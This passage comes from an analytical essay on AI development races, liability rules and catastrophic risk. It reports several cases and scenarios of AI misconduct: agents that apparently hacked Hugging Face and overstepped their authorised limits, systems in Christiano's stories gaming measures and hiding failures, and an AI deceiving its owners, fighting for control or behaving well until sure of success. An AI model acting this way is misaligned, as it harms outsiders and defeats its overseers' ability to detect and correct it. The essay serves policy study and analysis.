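Gan also calculates that a racing laboratory would wait another month only if doing so lowered the accumulated hazard, a running total of danger, by about 0.083. If the laboratories followed a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of the 0.083, and another 0.005 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize. However, Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race at an assumed speed, rather than measuring it in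 a real race.

The risk of a catastrophe can have no effect on developers' decisions, even when they would suffer from it too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which a disaster is equally bad for a player whether it or its rival causes it. Because the loss is the same either way, it gives the players no reason to choose differently, and they race as if the risk weren't there, however large it is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has a somewhat more hopeful result. In its model, two equally advanced firms both pause if they are only a little ahead of what safety research can handle, but race if they are far ahead of it.

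These are all theories, and like Askell and colleagues' argument about safety testing, they assume that arriving first is very valuable. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Anthropic's quick rise among Ramp's customers suggests that being early doesn't settle who leads, which supports Hanson. But developers may not expect the last stage of the race to work the same way.

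There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' behaviour depended on their position in the race and on what their opponents did. The researchers found this in exploratory analysis. Participants also risked only their own losses, so the experiment did not test how they would treat outsiders.

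### Small harms that add up

In these models, the harm comes from a single disaster. Two other accounts describe how competition could do great damage through many small harms, none of which would make the news.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that training makes AI systems good at whatever people can measure, but some important things are hard to measure. Reported crimes are easier to count than all crimes, and a company's profit is easier to measure than the good it does its customers. A system that learns to improve a measure may at first also improve what the measure is meant to track. As it becomes more capable, it finds more ways to improve the measure alone, such as discouraging people from reporting crimes.

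In Christiano's 2021 story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, AI systems run factories, design products and invest money, and people occasionally discover that a result that had looked good was bad. The developers respond by training their systems on better measures, which removes only the failures that people can detect. Eventually, the systems control much of what people see, and everything appears to be going well.

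In this story, competition does harm by making it hard to slow down and check. A company that hands its decisions to the new systems will report better results than a cautious rival, and investors can't see that some of those results are false. The cautious company loses money and customers, and a cautious country falls behind its rivals. El and Zou's experiment is a small version of the same selection, since the audience chose the more persuasive sales pitches without being able to check the product.

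A natural objection is that false results tend to be exposed eventually. A bridge that is sound only on paper still falls down, and a company that fakes its profits eventually runs out of cash. Companies already use bad measures, and competition often pushes them to replace the worst ones. Christiano answers that capable systems could delay this exposure for a long time. This seems possible, but only if the systems that check results fail in the same direction as the ones that produce them. Christiano also says that in the 2021 story, the technical problem is harder and the outcome worse than he expects.

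*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, starts from the premise that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, that dependence weakens, and so does one of the main reasons for companies and governments to take account of what people want. This could happen without any AI system deceiving anyone. Governments funded by oil are a partial parallel, because a state that doesn't need taxes from its citizens can more easily ignore them.

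Competition pushes organisations to replace people with AI systems, even though each replacement makes workers as a group slightly less necessary and so reduces their influence. Suppose a firm can save $20,000 a year by giving a job to an AI system. If it refuses, a rival that accepts can charge less, and customers encourage the replacement by buying the cheaper product. The harm is spread over everyone who works, and the firm bears almost none of it.

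The main objection is that people can keep power without being needed for work. Pensioners don't work, yet they own property and vote, and most governments treat them quite well. AI systems that faithfully serve their owners could also warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that property and votes depend on institutions, which could come to depend less on people. Pensioners also live among workers who expect to retire one day. Neither side has much evidence, since no economy has stopped needing most of its people. The step about competition looks sound to me for rivals in any industry, but the larger claim, that laws and elections wouldn't correct the result, is much more speculative.

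### Hanson's remedy

Tan's result suggests that a penalty falling only on the developer at fault could change a race, because it would not cancel out of the developer's decision as a loss that hits everyone equally does. Hanson proposes such a penalty in the blog post *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario where an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, but wants a policy that would help a lot if he is wrong and have few downsides if he is right.

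He reasons that the scenario requires many things to go wrong together, so for each full disaster there should be many near misses in which only some of them do. For example, an AI system might try to deceive its owners and fail. If near misses are expensive, and closer ones more so, developers who try to avoid them will also make the disaster less likely.

The proposal has three parts. Liability would be strict, so a developer would owe damages even if it had been careful. Developers would have to carry insurance, to prove that they could pay. And the damages would grow with the number of danger signs, according to the formula

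*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>

*H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers would choose. *N* is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm: the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, was negligently monitored by its owners, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole from others.

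Suppose the Hugging Face attack did $20 million of harm, *M* is $10 million and *F* is 2. A court could plausibly find four of the conditions, since capable agents took other people's property while OpenAI missed the warnings. OpenAI would then owe $480 million. If the court also found deliberate deception and a fight for control, OpenAI would owe $1.92 billion. Either sum would get a board's attention, but lawyers could dispute many of the findings behind it.

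Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about this scenario than Hanson, said he could see the rule "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide.

### Would the remedy work?

The first requirement is that near misses become known. Hanson has explained that his rule would apply only when somebody was hurt, so OpenAI would have owed nothing for the warnings in May and June, when stopping the agents would have been most useful. Outsiders know about those warnings because OpenAI published them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but at OpenAI's request and only for July 7 to 13. A developer that faced a bill of $1.92 billion might be less willing to publish, and incident-reporting laws would mostly not have required it to do so.

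Someone also has to claim the damages. Hugging Face didn't sue, even though the culprit was identifiable and had admitted responsibility. It might have sued if the damages had been larger, although Hanson later added that most of the extra money should go to a wider group than the victims.

Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing disasters. A company could train its agents to avoid the kinds of break-in that lead to lawsuits without fixing whatever made them overstep. Christiano's story has the same flaw, with damages as the measure.

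Insurers would then have to price the risk. They can price car accidents because they see millions of them, but the catastrophe has never happened, so nobody can work out from past claims how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe. The damages would depend on that ratio. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, far more than any company could pay. A court that wanted developers to take that harm into account would have to add $100 billion to the damages for each near miss if there is one catastrophe for every 100 near misses, but $10 billion if there is one for every 1,000.

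Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages award would bankrupt its developer, no plausible insurance policy would cover it, and most victims would get nothing. He therefore recommends using punitive damages to penalize developers earlier, while they can still pay. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on American law, similarly recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and larger punitive damages where the worst case is uninsurable.

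No court can collect damages after a disaster that kills everyone. Hanson accepts this, and his rule would charge developers for lesser harms beforehand. That works only if smaller, similar harms usually come before the worst disasters. An AI system that behaved well until it was sure of success would give its developer no near misses to pay for, and insurance would look cheap until the disaster happened. The 2026 incidents are mildly encouraging because the agents were clumsy and left plenty of evidence.

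A response with the same title, *Foom Liability* (2023), on the blog Bayesian Investor, guesses at the effects of a hypothetical international rule requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. It gives a 55% chance that the rule would amount to a ban that some developers would evade, and only a 10% chance that it would work as intended, with a delay of a year or two and more safety research. The post admits that these figures are intuitions. It still favours the idea because a laboratory that is overconfident about the risk of extinction can still respond to the cost of a medium-sized accident. That is probably the best argument for Hanson's rule, and it doesn't depend on anyone believing in foom.

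### Do developers restrain themselves?

Developers may take precautions even without the threat of damages. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026). Axios reported that in August OpenAI announced it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic stopped its outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

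These sacrifices were real, because Anthropic, a close rival, released a new model on September 22 while OpenAI was standing still. OpenAI had also become quicker to act than in June, when its staff let the test continue after the alarm.

But the early pauses were short. OpenAI began to release its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, about six weeks after it admitted responsibility for the attack. The pauses also followed public embarrassment and questions from attorneys general, so they can't show what a developer would do without that scrutiny. Competition can also lead a developer to abandon a promise to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its rivals, according to Semafor.

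Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down together, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model explains why a company might sincerely want this and keep racing in the meantime. One company slowing down alone achieves much less. In Gan's model, if one of three laboratories almost stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of their computing power devoted to it from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. The White House accord wouldn't change this because, as Gan points out, it sets no limit on speed.

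OpenAI's own tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, before the model could hurt anyone outside the company. An agent that exceeds its limits could delete a customer's files as easily as it could break into someone else's server, so customers and outsiders both benefit from preventing this. Competition therefore gives a developer a selfish reason to delay release. It gives much less reason to hold back a model that follows its customers' instructions perfectly and harms only other people.
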